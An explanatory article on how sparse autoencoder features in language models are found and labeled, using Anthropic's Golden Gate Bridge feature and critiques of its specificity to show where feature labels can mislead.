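# Sparse autoencoder features and the concepts they are named after

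## How sparse autoencoder features are found and named

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components from a very large set. Researchers call these components features or, in many papers, latents. Each feature is active on only some text, and researchers usually name it based on the text that activates it most. The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024).

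A feature's label is a guess about what the feature stands for. The feature may also activate on text unrelated to the label, and it may fail to activate on text that the label fits. A label's strength as evidence about the model depends on how the features arise in training and how people check the labels.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer computes long lists of numbers for each token, called activations. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) transform what is already there, and each block adds its output to the total, which later blocks take as input. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and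 colleagues (2026) therefore write the residual stream at any layer as the token's starting representation plus everything that earlier blocks have added. This makes the residual stream a convenient place to look for features. It is also smaller than the MLP layers, so an autoencoder for it takes less compute to train, which Templeton and colleagues gave as one of their reasons for using it.

Individual neurons, each a single number in the hidden layer of an MLP block, are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic.

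According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the activation vector's length along that direction gives the concept's strength. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model uses many more of these directions than the space has dimensions. The directions cannot all be perpendicular to each other, but a high-dimensional space has room for a very large number that are nearly so. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are present at any one token. If both hypotheses hold, a neuron looks polysemantic because it is a single axis, and many concept directions have a component along it.

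Barez and colleagues treat the linear representation and superposition hypotheses as unproven. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in a model's activations, and adding a single direction to the activations can shift the model's output in the expected way, but researchers have also found representations that are curved or spread over several dimensions. A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition either. Bricken and colleagues give the counterexample of a model with one neuron, either on or off, that must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D. If the neuron fires only in A, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

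### The autoencoder

Take an activation vector x, for example the residual stream at one token in one layer. The autoencoder has a dictionary of features, usually many more than x has entries. Its encoder gives every feature an activation:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the list of encoder weights for feature i and cᵢ is a constant. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so a feature is either silent or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

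x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their activations, plus a constant vector b. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small, on average over a very large number of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes activations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, because without it, as Templeton and colleagues point out, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match, without making the code any sparser.

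Dictionaries vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). The average number of features active on one token is called L0, and it is normally a tiny fraction of the number in the dictionary.

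The loss contains no term for meaning. Training favours features that help reconstruct activations with few features active, and people check only afterwards whether a feature matches a concept they recognise. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly by having a direction for each, yet reveal no structure. A low loss is thus a poor guide to whether the features are good. Bricken and colleagues searched at length for a single measure of feature quality, then settled on a mix of measures that included inspecting the features by eye.

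Later designs mostly change the rule for which features count as active:

- ReLU: every feature with a positive encoder score is active, and the charge in the loss keeps most scores at zero.
- TopK, the design Gao and colleagues used: only the k highest scores on each token survive.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*: the n × k highest scores survive across a batch of n tokens, so that some tokens get more features than others.
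- JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024): each feature has its own learned threshold, and scores below it become zero.

The activation function affects labels because it determines when a feature counts as active. The penalty in the ReLU loss pushes all activations towards zero but leaves many weak ones above it. TopK removes most of these, and Gao and colleagues found that a randomly chosen activation was then more likely to fit a single meaning. However, a TopK feature can be inactive even when its concept is present, because k other features scored higher on that token. BatchTopK loosens this limit by letting the number of active features vary between tokens. In tests by Bussmann and colleagues, some tokens had one active feature and others had more than 80.

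### How a feature gets its label

Training returns numbered features without names. The usual way of naming one has three steps.

1. Run a large body of text through the model and the autoencoder, record how strongly the feature fires on each token, and collect the passages where it fires most strongly.
2. Have a person or a language model read those passages and write a short description of what they have in common.
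3. Give the description, and nothing else about the feature, to a language model, and have it predict how strongly the feature fires on text that played no part in step 2. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is the automated interpretability score.

The automated method comes from work on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write and score descriptions for the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to autoencoder features, using Claude to write the descriptions and predict activations from them. For each feature, they used 60 snippets of nine tokens, giving 540 predictions, and computed Spearman's rank correlation with the true activations. Features scored clearly better than neurons. They also did better when one of the researchers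 graded 412 slices of activity from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. On the grading rubric, anything above 8 meant quite interpretable. The median slice from a feature got 12 and the median slice from a neuron got 0, which meant that the grader could not form a guess about it.

That is good evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons, but weaker evidence that any given label is right. Autoencoders with random parts have since reached scores nearly as high.

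Step 1 can also mislead, because the strongest firings are a small and unusual part of everything a feature does. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to anyone who reads only the top examples. They therefore divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic script feature fires, an enrichment of about 600 times. Arabic's share is 98% among the feature's strongest firings but only 25% among its weakest.

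They answer that strong activations matter most because they move the model's output more than weak ones. In a one-layer model this is close to a mathematical fact, because a feature's effect on the scores for the next token is almost linear in its activation. For deeper models, they acknowledge that the claim rests on conjecture and heuristic argument.

A label can also be too broad for its feature. Gao and colleagues describe a neuron from the GPT-2 work that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" still scored well, because every text that made the neuron fire strongly contained the word, and a small test rarely includes any of the many sentences with "stop" where the neuron doesn't fire. They expect this kind of error to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specialised.

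### Specificity and sensitivity

Two conditional probabilities keep these errors apart. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) define them as follows:

specificity = P(concept present | feature fires)

sensitivity = P(feature fires | concept present)

In machine learning, specificity and sensitivity are usually called precision and recall. In medical testing, "specificity" instead means the share of healthy people who test negative. Both measures depend on the threshold for a firing and on whether one counts tokens or whole passages. Specificity is much easier to measure, because it only requires reading a sample of the feature's firings. Sensitivity requires a fair sample of all the text in which the concept occurs, including in forms nobody thought of, and Templeton and colleagues concede that they had trouble measuring it.

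A label can look right even when the feature fires mostly on other subjects and misses most passages about the concept it is named after. Suppose a collection of 100,000 passages contains 500 about volcanoes, and a feature fires on 400 passages in the collection. The 20 strongest firings are all on vivid accounts of eruptions, so the feature is labeled "volcanoes". But only 100 of the 400 passages are about volcanoes. The other 300 are about things like a pressure cooker, a crowd bursting into applause, or a riot after weeks of tension. The feature also does not fire on 400 of the volcano passages, most of which are dry geology or travel advice.

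| Firings counted | Passages where the feature fires | Of these, about volcanoes | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 100 | 25% | 20% |
| Only those at half the highest recorded activation or more | 40 | 38 | 95% | 7.6% |

The feature does carry information, since only one in 200 random passages is about volcanoes, compared with one in four passages where the feature fires. But anyone who used it to find volcano passages would miss four out of five of them. Counting only strong firings corrects the low specificity but lowers the sensitivity further, so the specificity of strong firings alone is little indication of how much of the concept the feature covers.

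### Two precedents from the study of neurons

Both weaknesses were known before sparse autoencoders became popular. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, an earlier language model from Google. They collected the sentences that activated a given neuron most strongly, as in step 1 above, but did this on different datasets. The top sentences for the same neuron could suggest different concepts in different datasets. A researcher who looked at only one dataset could therefore conclude that the neuron had one simple meaning when its behaviour was far more complex. The researchers attributed this effect to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and to the narrow range of possible English that any ordinary collection of text covers.

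They found the same illusion for linear combinations of activations. An autoencoder feature's encoder score is also a linear combination of activations, plus a constant, so a tidy set of top examples from one body of text is weak evidence that the feature stands for a single concept.

The other precedent is an audit of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons. OpenAI had published descriptions for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored 0.8 or higher, which OpenAI said meant that they covered most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these high-scoring descriptions, using two sets of sentences for each. It checked whether the neuron fired on words that fit the description, and whether the description fit other text on which the neuron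 did fire.

The result was a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. Huang and colleagues treat the description as the predictor, which swaps the two terms. Their precision is the share of fitting texts on which the neuron fires (sensitivity as defined above), and their recall is the share of firings that fit the description (specificity). So even the best-rated neurons did not fire on about a third of the text their labels described, and half of their firings fell outside the label. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The labels were still informative, since the real pairs of neurons and descriptions scored 0.56 on a combined measure (F1), while random pairs scored zero. But within this top group, GPT-4's own score did not help tell good labels from bad ones, as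 its correlation with F1 was −0.1.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a high score. The original test used ten passages, five where the neuron fired most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose the label is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron fires only on 2000. The test exposes the mistake only if one of the five random passages mentions 2001, which is very unlikely in a large body of text. Similarly, the volcano feature's label is wrong on 700 of the 100,000 passages, or 0.7%, so five random passages would include none of these errors more than 96% of the time. A test like this would nearly always pass the label, even though it has 25% specificity and 20% sensitivity.

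Their figures concern neurons, and defenders of autoencoders can fairly answer that features are meant to replace neurons. But the procedure carries over, because feature labels come from the same kind of examples and the same kind of score. Bricken and colleagues reduced the problem by drawing half of their test snippets from across the whole range of activation. This helps to expose activations that don't fit the label, but it does less to test sensitivity, because text on which a feature wrongly fails to activate still enters the test only by chance.

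### Three meanings of "true concept"

People mean at least three different things when they ask whether a feature matches its true concept.

One is the human concept, what people ordinarily mean by "volcano". Specificity and sensitivity measure agreement with this concept. It is the easiest of the three to test, though its boundaries are vague. Huang and colleagues had to decide whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003 before they could score anything, and they remark that explanations often need further explanation.

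Another is the model's own variable, a quantity the model computes and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. Theorists call this the "true feature". They assume that activations are a sparse sum of fixed directions plus noise, and ask whether an autoencoder recovers those directions, apart from their order and scale. Mathematical guarantees of recovery exist when the directions are close to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think that strong overlap between directions is probably unavoidable in large language models, in which case different sparse sums can produce the same activations and researchers cannot tell from the data which one is right. Researchers can check recovery with certainty only in synthetic data, where they chose the directions themselves. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some deep sense made of features or whether features are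 "just a convenient post-hoc description".

The third is whatever predicts behaviour. Researchers change the feature's activation and see how the model's output changes, which they can do without a label. This tests whether the model uses a concept, since it can encode one without using it. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a different prompt, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons affected the output in the way their labels implied. With autoencoder features, researchers more often run this kind of test by steering, which means setting a feature's activation by hand.

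A feature can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, which gives defenders a serious reply to low specificity figures. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that the set of inputs on which a unit fires can count as a concept, so a unit is polysemantic only relative to a human vocabulary. For example, the volcano feature may track pressure that builds up and is suddenly released. If so, it fires correctly on the pressure cooker and the riot, and its label is wrong.

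If researchers replace a feature's "volcano" label, they must also give up the claim that the model has a volcano feature. They then need to test the new label on text that wasn't used to choose it. Without this requirement, every feature would count as representing a concept, no matter what it fired on.

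## The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. The autoencoders have about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest, so Templeton and colleagues call it 34M/31164353. About 65% of the features in that autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that were. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

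The researchers picked this feature and three others (for brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure) because their meanings looked straightforward. They say the four are not representative of the rest, so the bridge feature is a favourable case for labels. They wanted to show that the bridge is reliably present in the text when the feature fires, and that changing the feature's activation changes the model's output to match.

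### What makes it fire most strongly

The paper prints five of the 20 passages that activate the feature most, and all five name the bridge. One describes a park next to it, another compares something's colour to the bridge's, and a third is about getting to the bridge before sunset.

The same dictionary has other features that respond to the bridge's name. On the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features are:

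- the Golden Gate Bridge feature itself
- a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages
- a feature for phrases that contain "Golden Gate"
- a feature for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- a feature for landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

The autoencoder represents a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge as a sum of several features, and the one named after the bridge is the strongest.

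The feature also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. Some features fire on almost any image, so the researchers removed those that also fired on a photograph of Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active on an image of the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature's strong activity corresponds to the bridge and not just to its English name.

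### How Claude 3 Opus graded the firings

Bricken and colleagues could test their Arabic script feature by checking which characters were in the text. A passage can be about the Golden Gate Bridge without naming it, so Templeton and colleagues could not use a check like this. They drew about 1,000 firings of the feature from the autoencoder's training data and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, grade how well the label fitted the text around each one. The four-level rubric uses "highlighted text" to mean the tokens where the feature fires.

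| Grade | How the label relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text. |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the context near it. |
| 1 | It has only a vague connection to the text, or fits a part of the context further away. |
| 0 | It is completely irrelevant throughout the context. |

Templeton and colleagues checked some of the grades by hand, then plotted how often each grade occurred at each level of activation. Opus judged all the strong firings to be highly consistent with the label, and the grades fall as activation weakens. The researchers say the weaker firings include related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments, and that the feature seems to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They chart the results but do not give an overall specificity for the feature.

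Any such figure would depend on which grades count as a success. A passage about Alcatraz, the island prison in San Francisco Bay, could get a 1 or a 2 without mentioning the bridge. Counting only grade 3 would give the share of firings that are about the bridge, while counting every grade above 0 would also include those that are only related to it.

### The objection that most firings are weak

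In June 2024 Robert_AIZI, a researcher who had also trained sparse autoencoders, posted a critique on the forum LessWrong titled *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. Robert_AIZI accepts that the feature corresponds to the bridge at very high activation, but such firings are rare. The post argues that, by Anthropic's own grading, the median firing is irrelevant to the bridge and the label describes the feature well for less than 10% of its firings. Robert_AIZI compares this to naming water "the drowning liquid", which reflects a real association in extreme cases but does little to describe the usual ones.

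The 10% figure and the claim about the median were read off a published chart rather than measured. According to the post, the 10% comes from "an eyeballing of the graph". The general pattern is less open to dispute, since Templeton and colleagues agree that the feature becomes less specific as its activation weakens.

The post also argues that Anthropic's online feature browser makes the problem easy to miss, because it shows examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength. If most firings are weak, the upper intervals contain a tiny share of them but still fill most of the page. Robert_AIZI suggested printing each interval's share of the firings beside its examples.

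How much this matters depends on how the feature is used. Turning a feature up to change the model's behaviour could work well even if the label fits only the strongest activations. Using a feature to detect what its label describes is harder. Robert_AIZI gives the example of a feature that Anthropic labeled "code error". A system that shut the model down whenever this feature fired would constantly do so for things that aren't code errors. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the system would then miss some real errors.

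### Related and unrelated text

When the feature fires weakly on Alcatraz, its label is too narrow, and something like "the Golden Gate Bridge and, more weakly, places like it" would fix it. A weak firing on a recipe would instead suggest noise or a feature with several meanings, because no small change to the label would cover it.

All the examples of weak firings that Templeton and colleagues give for the bridge feature are on text about related subjects, such as other bridges and monuments. Grade 0, however, means that the label is irrelevant to the whole context. If Robert_AIZI read the chart correctly and Opus graded correctly, the feature typically fires on unrelated text, and the published examples represent only a minority of its weak firings.

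The line between the two kinds is not always clear. The transit infrastructure feature fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Templeton and colleagues offer this as a sign that weak firings keep some connection to the label, presumably because transit infrastructure and through-holes both involve passing through something, but a stricter grader could call the instructions irrelevant. In other cases the only link is a word. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a Space Shuttle feature that fires more weakly on "shuttle" in a passage unrelated to space, and on "enterprise" where it means the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise instead of the shuttle of that name.

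### Anthropic's explanations

Templeton and colleagues offer five possible reasons why the feature is less specific at low activation:

- Graded confidence: the model may use activation strength to represent how sure it is that the concept is present. A weak firing would then mean something like "possibly the Golden Gate Bridge".
- Related ideas: the feature may fire strongly on central examples of its concept and weakly on neighbouring ones, such as other San Francisco landmarks.
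- An imperfect dictionary: the autoencoder may be unable to separate features cleanly, so that some weak firings are errors of the tool and reflect nothing in the model.
- Interference: the directions that the model uses are not exactly perpendicular. This may make it hard for Sonnet itself to activate a feature on precisely the right text.
- A slightly wrong label: the feature may have a consistent function that differs a little from its description, with the difference showing mainly at low activation.

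Graded confidence can be consistent with an irrelevant median firing because the bridge is a rare subject. Suppose that one passage in 100,000 concerns the bridge, and that one in ten passages with a weak firing does. Nine in ten weak firings would then be irrelevant, yet a passage with a weak firing would still be 10,000 times more likely than an average passage to concern the bridge. This explanation predicts that relevance grades rise steadily with activation, but a feature with random noise at the bottom of its range would produce much the same chart.

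It is also hard to tell whether a weak activation reflects a related idea or interference. Anthropic reported that the features closest in direction to this one represent Alcatraz, Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors basketball team and *Vertigo*, a Hitchcock film set in San Francisco. An activation vector with a large Alcatraz component will therefore also have some component along the bridge feature's direction, which could be enough for the encoder to give the bridge feature a small positive value. The feature would then fire weakly on Alcatraz text whether or not the model was using the concept of the bridge there.

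Templeton and colleagues do not test the five explanations against each other. They reissued the paper in May 2026, but its discussion of specificity has the same explanations and no new measurements. The reissue adds an abstract, in which they acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

### Counting firings and weighing them

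Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about low specificity among the weakest activations, because they expect these to mean little and argue that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. They also observed that rounding activations below a threshold to zero can make the weakest remaining activations more specific without adding much to the reconstruction error. JumpReLU autoencoders build a similar threshold into each feature.

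One commenter on Robert_AIZI's post made the related suggestion of adding up the strengths of the firings instead of counting them, and measuring what share of the total falls on text about the bridge. An invented example, whose numbers are not estimates for the real feature, shows how much this choice matters. In the example, a feature fires 1,000 times at only three strengths, each expressed as a share of the feature's maximum.

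| Strength | Firings | Relevant firings | Sum of strengths | Sum on relevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 700 | 70 (10%) | 35 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 60 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 100 (100%) | 80 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 290 | 175 | 119.5 |

Specificity by count is 290 out of 1,000, or 29%. This is the chance that the text is relevant if we know that the feature is active but not how strongly. It is the relevant figure for an alarm that goes off whenever the feature fires, and the closest one to Robert_AIZI's complaint.

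Relevant text accounts for 119.5 of the feature's total activation of 175, so its specificity weighted by strength is 68%. This measure is appropriate for questions about what the feature contributes to the model, provided that a firing's effect is proportional to its strength.

A cut-off at 0.25 removes the weak firings and leaves 300, of which 220 are relevant. An alarm with that threshold would be right 73% of the time but would miss 70 of the 290 relevant firings. A cut-off at 0.5 would make every alarm correct but would miss 190 of the relevant firings, about two thirds.

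The median firing in this example has a strength of 0.05 and a 90% chance of being irrelevant, while every strong firing is on the right subject. So Robert_AIZI and Anthropic could both be right about a feature like this. None of the three figures counts cases where the text is about the bridge but the feature does not fire, so none of them measures sensitivity.

The example also shows why the rounding result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The autoencoder's reconstruction error is a sum of squares, and squaring shrinks small activations relative to large ones. The weak firings are 70% of all firings and 20% of the total activation, but only about 2% of the sum of squared activations. Deleting them would barely change the reconstruction error, whether or not later layers use them, as long as the existing error does not happen to line up with the feature's direction. A small rise in reconstruction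 error therefore shows only that weak firings make up little of the activation vector.

### Weak firings in other computations

The commenter who proposed weighting by strength also cautioned against dismissing weak activations, because later parts of a model combine features from earlier parts. For example, a later feature might add together the Golden Gate Bridge feature and a feature for positive sentiment. A researcher who knows the bridge feature's label can explain what the later feature is doing when the bridge feature is strongly active, but the label doesn't help when both inputs are weak, because nobody has worked out what a weak bridge activation represents.

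The same could be true of the code error feature. If its weak firings feed other computations, removing it would damage abilities that have nothing to do with code errors. Weak firings of several features, each named after something else, might also together represent a concept such as deception. A researcher who rounded weak activations to zero would then lose the evidence that the concept was represented.

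The thread has no experiment to support this argument about what could happen. The commenter says that removing weak activations harms the model's predictions, though less than removing strong ones, but gives no figures. The commenter also cites an Anthropic result as evidence on the other side. When Templeton and colleagues set the code error feature to −5 times its maximum on code that contained a bug, Sonnet predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug. However, that change is too large to be a good guide to what the feature does at a few percent of its maximum.

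A different part of Anthropic's paper gives some numbers on how activation relates to effect. The researchers measured the effect of individual features by ablation, which means setting a feature to zero at one token and seeing how much the model's preference between two possible next words changes. They also used a quick approximation called attribution:

effect of feature i ≈ fᵢ × (g · dᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient, a vector describing how small changes in the residual stream affect the preference. For one feature in one context, the term in brackets is fixed, so a firing twice as strong has about twice the effect. This supports Anthropic's claim that strong firings matter more. But the term in brackets varies between features and contexts, so a weakly active feature can have a large effect if the model is very sensitive to its direction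 at that point.

The researchers compared these measures in full on two prompts, where a feature's activation had a correlation of only 0.12 with the effect of ablating it, while its attribution had a correlation of about 0.81. On one of the prompts, which asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were also among the ten with the largest effects. The Los Angeles Lakers and California features were among the five with the largest effects, but they ranked 70th and 97th by activation.

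These rankings compare different features, so they do not show that a weak firing of the bridge feature matters. The researchers also call the example somewhat cherry-picked. But the results are evidence against using activation strength alone to decide which features in a list are worth reading.

Ignoring weak firings is also a problem if strong ones are rare. Robert_AIZI asked Anthropic to measure what share of tokens have at least one feature above a given fraction of its maximum, such as half. If the share is small, labels that hold only for strong firings won't describe most of the text the model processes, even if every label is accurate.

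### Steering and Golden Gate Claude

To test whether the feature influences behaviour, Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the part that the autoencoder reconstructs and the remaining error. They fixed the bridge feature's activation in the reconstructed part at ten times its highest recorded value, left the error unchanged, and ran the rest of the model. They did this at every token of every input.

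When asked about its physical form, Sonnet usually answered that it had none because it was an AI model. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, its answer began, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Turning the transit infrastructure feature up to five times its maximum had a milder effect. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model recommended walking across the bridge instead of just walking.

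In the week of the paper's release, Anthropic put Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up, on its website for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison reports in *Golden Gate Claude* that when he asked it for names for a pet pelican, it suggested "Golden Gate" as a match for the bird's orange colour and suspension cables.

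Anthropic stresses that nobody had told the model to play a part or trained it on new examples. The only change was to one feature's activation, and that made the model talk about the bridge. The researchers had already labeled the feature from the text that activates it, before they saw how it affected the output, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The test is therefore strong evidence that the feature has a causal link to the bridge.

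Such directions also seem hard to find with only a few examples. Templeton and colleagues took seven features that steered the model successfully and built an alternative direction for each, subtracting the average activations on one or two texts without the concept from those on one or two texts with it. The alternatives worked about as well as the features in two cases and failed to steer the model usefully in the other five. The researchers add that other methods might match or outperform features when more examples are available.

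Steering is uncertain evidence of what the weak firings mean, partly because it uses values far outside the feature's normal range. A firing at 0.05 of the maximum is 200 times weaker than the setting that made Sonnet describe itself as a bridge. Templeton and colleagues report that interesting results typically required values outside the range they had observed in ordinary text, and that extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, usually made the model produce nonsense. They suspect that steering needs such large values because it changes only one feature, which in ordinary text would be active along with several related ones.

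A more basic reason is that steering bypasses the encoder, which determines when a feature fires, and tests only the feature's direction in the decoder. Golden Gate Claude would behave the same way even if nine out of ten of the feature's firings were on recipes and tax forms. To learn about the weak firings, researchers would have to find texts that produce them, set the feature to zero there, and see whether and how the output changes.

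### A test of the method on an open model

Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried the same approach on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with publicly available autoencoders. They chose a feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" as their counterpart to the bridge feature. It fired on coffee text in English, German and Japanese, but did not fire on the coffee terms "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema".

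They wrote sentences to fit each of Anthropic's four grades and measured how strongly the feature fired on them, whereas Anthropic had collected firings and then graded them. The highest and the average activation both rose from each grade to the next, which confirms that the feature responds more strongly to text closer to its label. This method cannot reveal firings on text that nobody thought to write, which is the problem Robert_AIZI raised about the bridge feature.

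Steering also worked, changing the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. But the results depended on the feature, the size of the change and the layer. Steering tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and to have little effect in late ones.

Another feature, in a later layer, had the label "references to coffee" but responded to the token "coff" in general, including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". In this case steering did reveal that the label was wrong, but only because the researchers tried a prompt unrelated to coffee. Prompts about drinks could have made the same label look right. The published steering examples for the bridge feature test whether the bridge appears in the output, but not what else the feature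 might do.

### Wikipedia articles in six languages

Templeton and colleagues did one small check of the feature's sensitivity. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, removed any English text in brackets, and ran each sentence through the model. The bridge feature fired strongly on all six sentences and had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary on each one.

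The feature fired without the English name, so it must respond to something more general than a particular spelling. This makes the label more convincing, because the top examples in English text would have looked similar if the feature detected only the English phrase. But the first sentence of an encyclopedia article about the bridge is about as central an example of the concept as possible. Six such sentences don't show how often the feature fires when someone mentions the bridge in passing, or calls it only "the bridge" in a story set in San Francisco.

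Sensitivity is hard to measure partly because it is difficult to get a fair sample of text. Another reason, according to Templeton and colleagues, is that a feature may represent something narrower than its label, in which case it should not fire on some of the text the label suggests. Robert_AIZI proposed a simple first test, which is to search a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plot how strongly the feature fires each time. This would miss indirect references, but it would measure sensitivity in the easiest cases.

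### Comparison with neurons

The researchers also compared features with the model's own neurons, using randomly chosen features from the 1-million-feature dictionary. The results are therefore not specific to the bridge feature and do not depend on hand-picked examples. They used Claude 3 Opus to compute automated interpretability scores for 100 features and 100 neurons, and the features scored significantly higher on average. On the four-grade rubric, the features' firings were also significantly more specific than those of neurons in the preceding layer.

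Neurons went through the same procedure and did worse than features, which answers the objection that a language model could find a plausible label for anything. However, like the earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues, this result is relative, so a feature could do better than nearly every neuron and still have 29% specificity by count.

Features also differed from neurons. For 82% of the features in a random sample, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature's activation. When the researchers looked at some of the best-matching neurons, they found almost no resemblance in meaning to the features. Robert_AIZI thought 0.3 was surprisingly high, because correlations in a simulation with random numbers stayed below 0.02. But features and neurons respond to the same text, so some correlation above chance is expected. For example, a neuron that fires on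 place names will have some correlation with a feature for any particular place. A correlation of 0.3 means that the neuron accounts for 9% of the variance in the feature's activation.

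## Weak activations across many features

The Golden Gate Bridge feature fits its label less well when it is weakly active, but we can't tell from one hand-picked feature how common this pattern is. Other researchers have since tested features not chosen for their clarity, across several models and autoencoder designs.

### The limits OpenAI stated for its GPT-4 autoencoder

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) announces the 16-million-feature autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained. According to its list of limitations, many features fire with no clear pattern or show "spurious activations unrelated to the concept they seem to usually encode". OpenAI added that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. The announcement is evidence that the problem exists in GPT-4, but it gives no figures for how many features or firings are affected.

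The problem remained even though the autoencoder used TopK. In tests on GPT-2, Gao and colleagues ran a program that describes each feature as a set of short word patterns. The share of firings these patterns covered was more than 1.5 times as large for TopK features as for ReLU features, which suggests that TopK features fire spuriously less often.

The GPT-4 features also leave out part of what the model computes. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. OpenAI suggested that fully mapping the concepts in a leading model might require billions or trillions of features.

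### The intruder test

A feature can get a low automated interpretability score because it has no single meaning or because its label is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separate these causes with a test that uses no labels:

1. Record where a feature fires in a large body of text, and divide the firings by strength into ten groups of equal size.
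2. Choose one of these tenths at random and draw four passages of 32 tokens from it. Mark the tokens where the feature fires.
3. Add an intruder, a passage where other features fire but this one does not. Mark about as many tokens in it, chosen at random.
4. Ask a person or a language model which of the five passages is the intruder.

Paulo and Belrose served as the human judges, without knowing which tenth the passages came from. They tested 56 features from autoencoders trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, and found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

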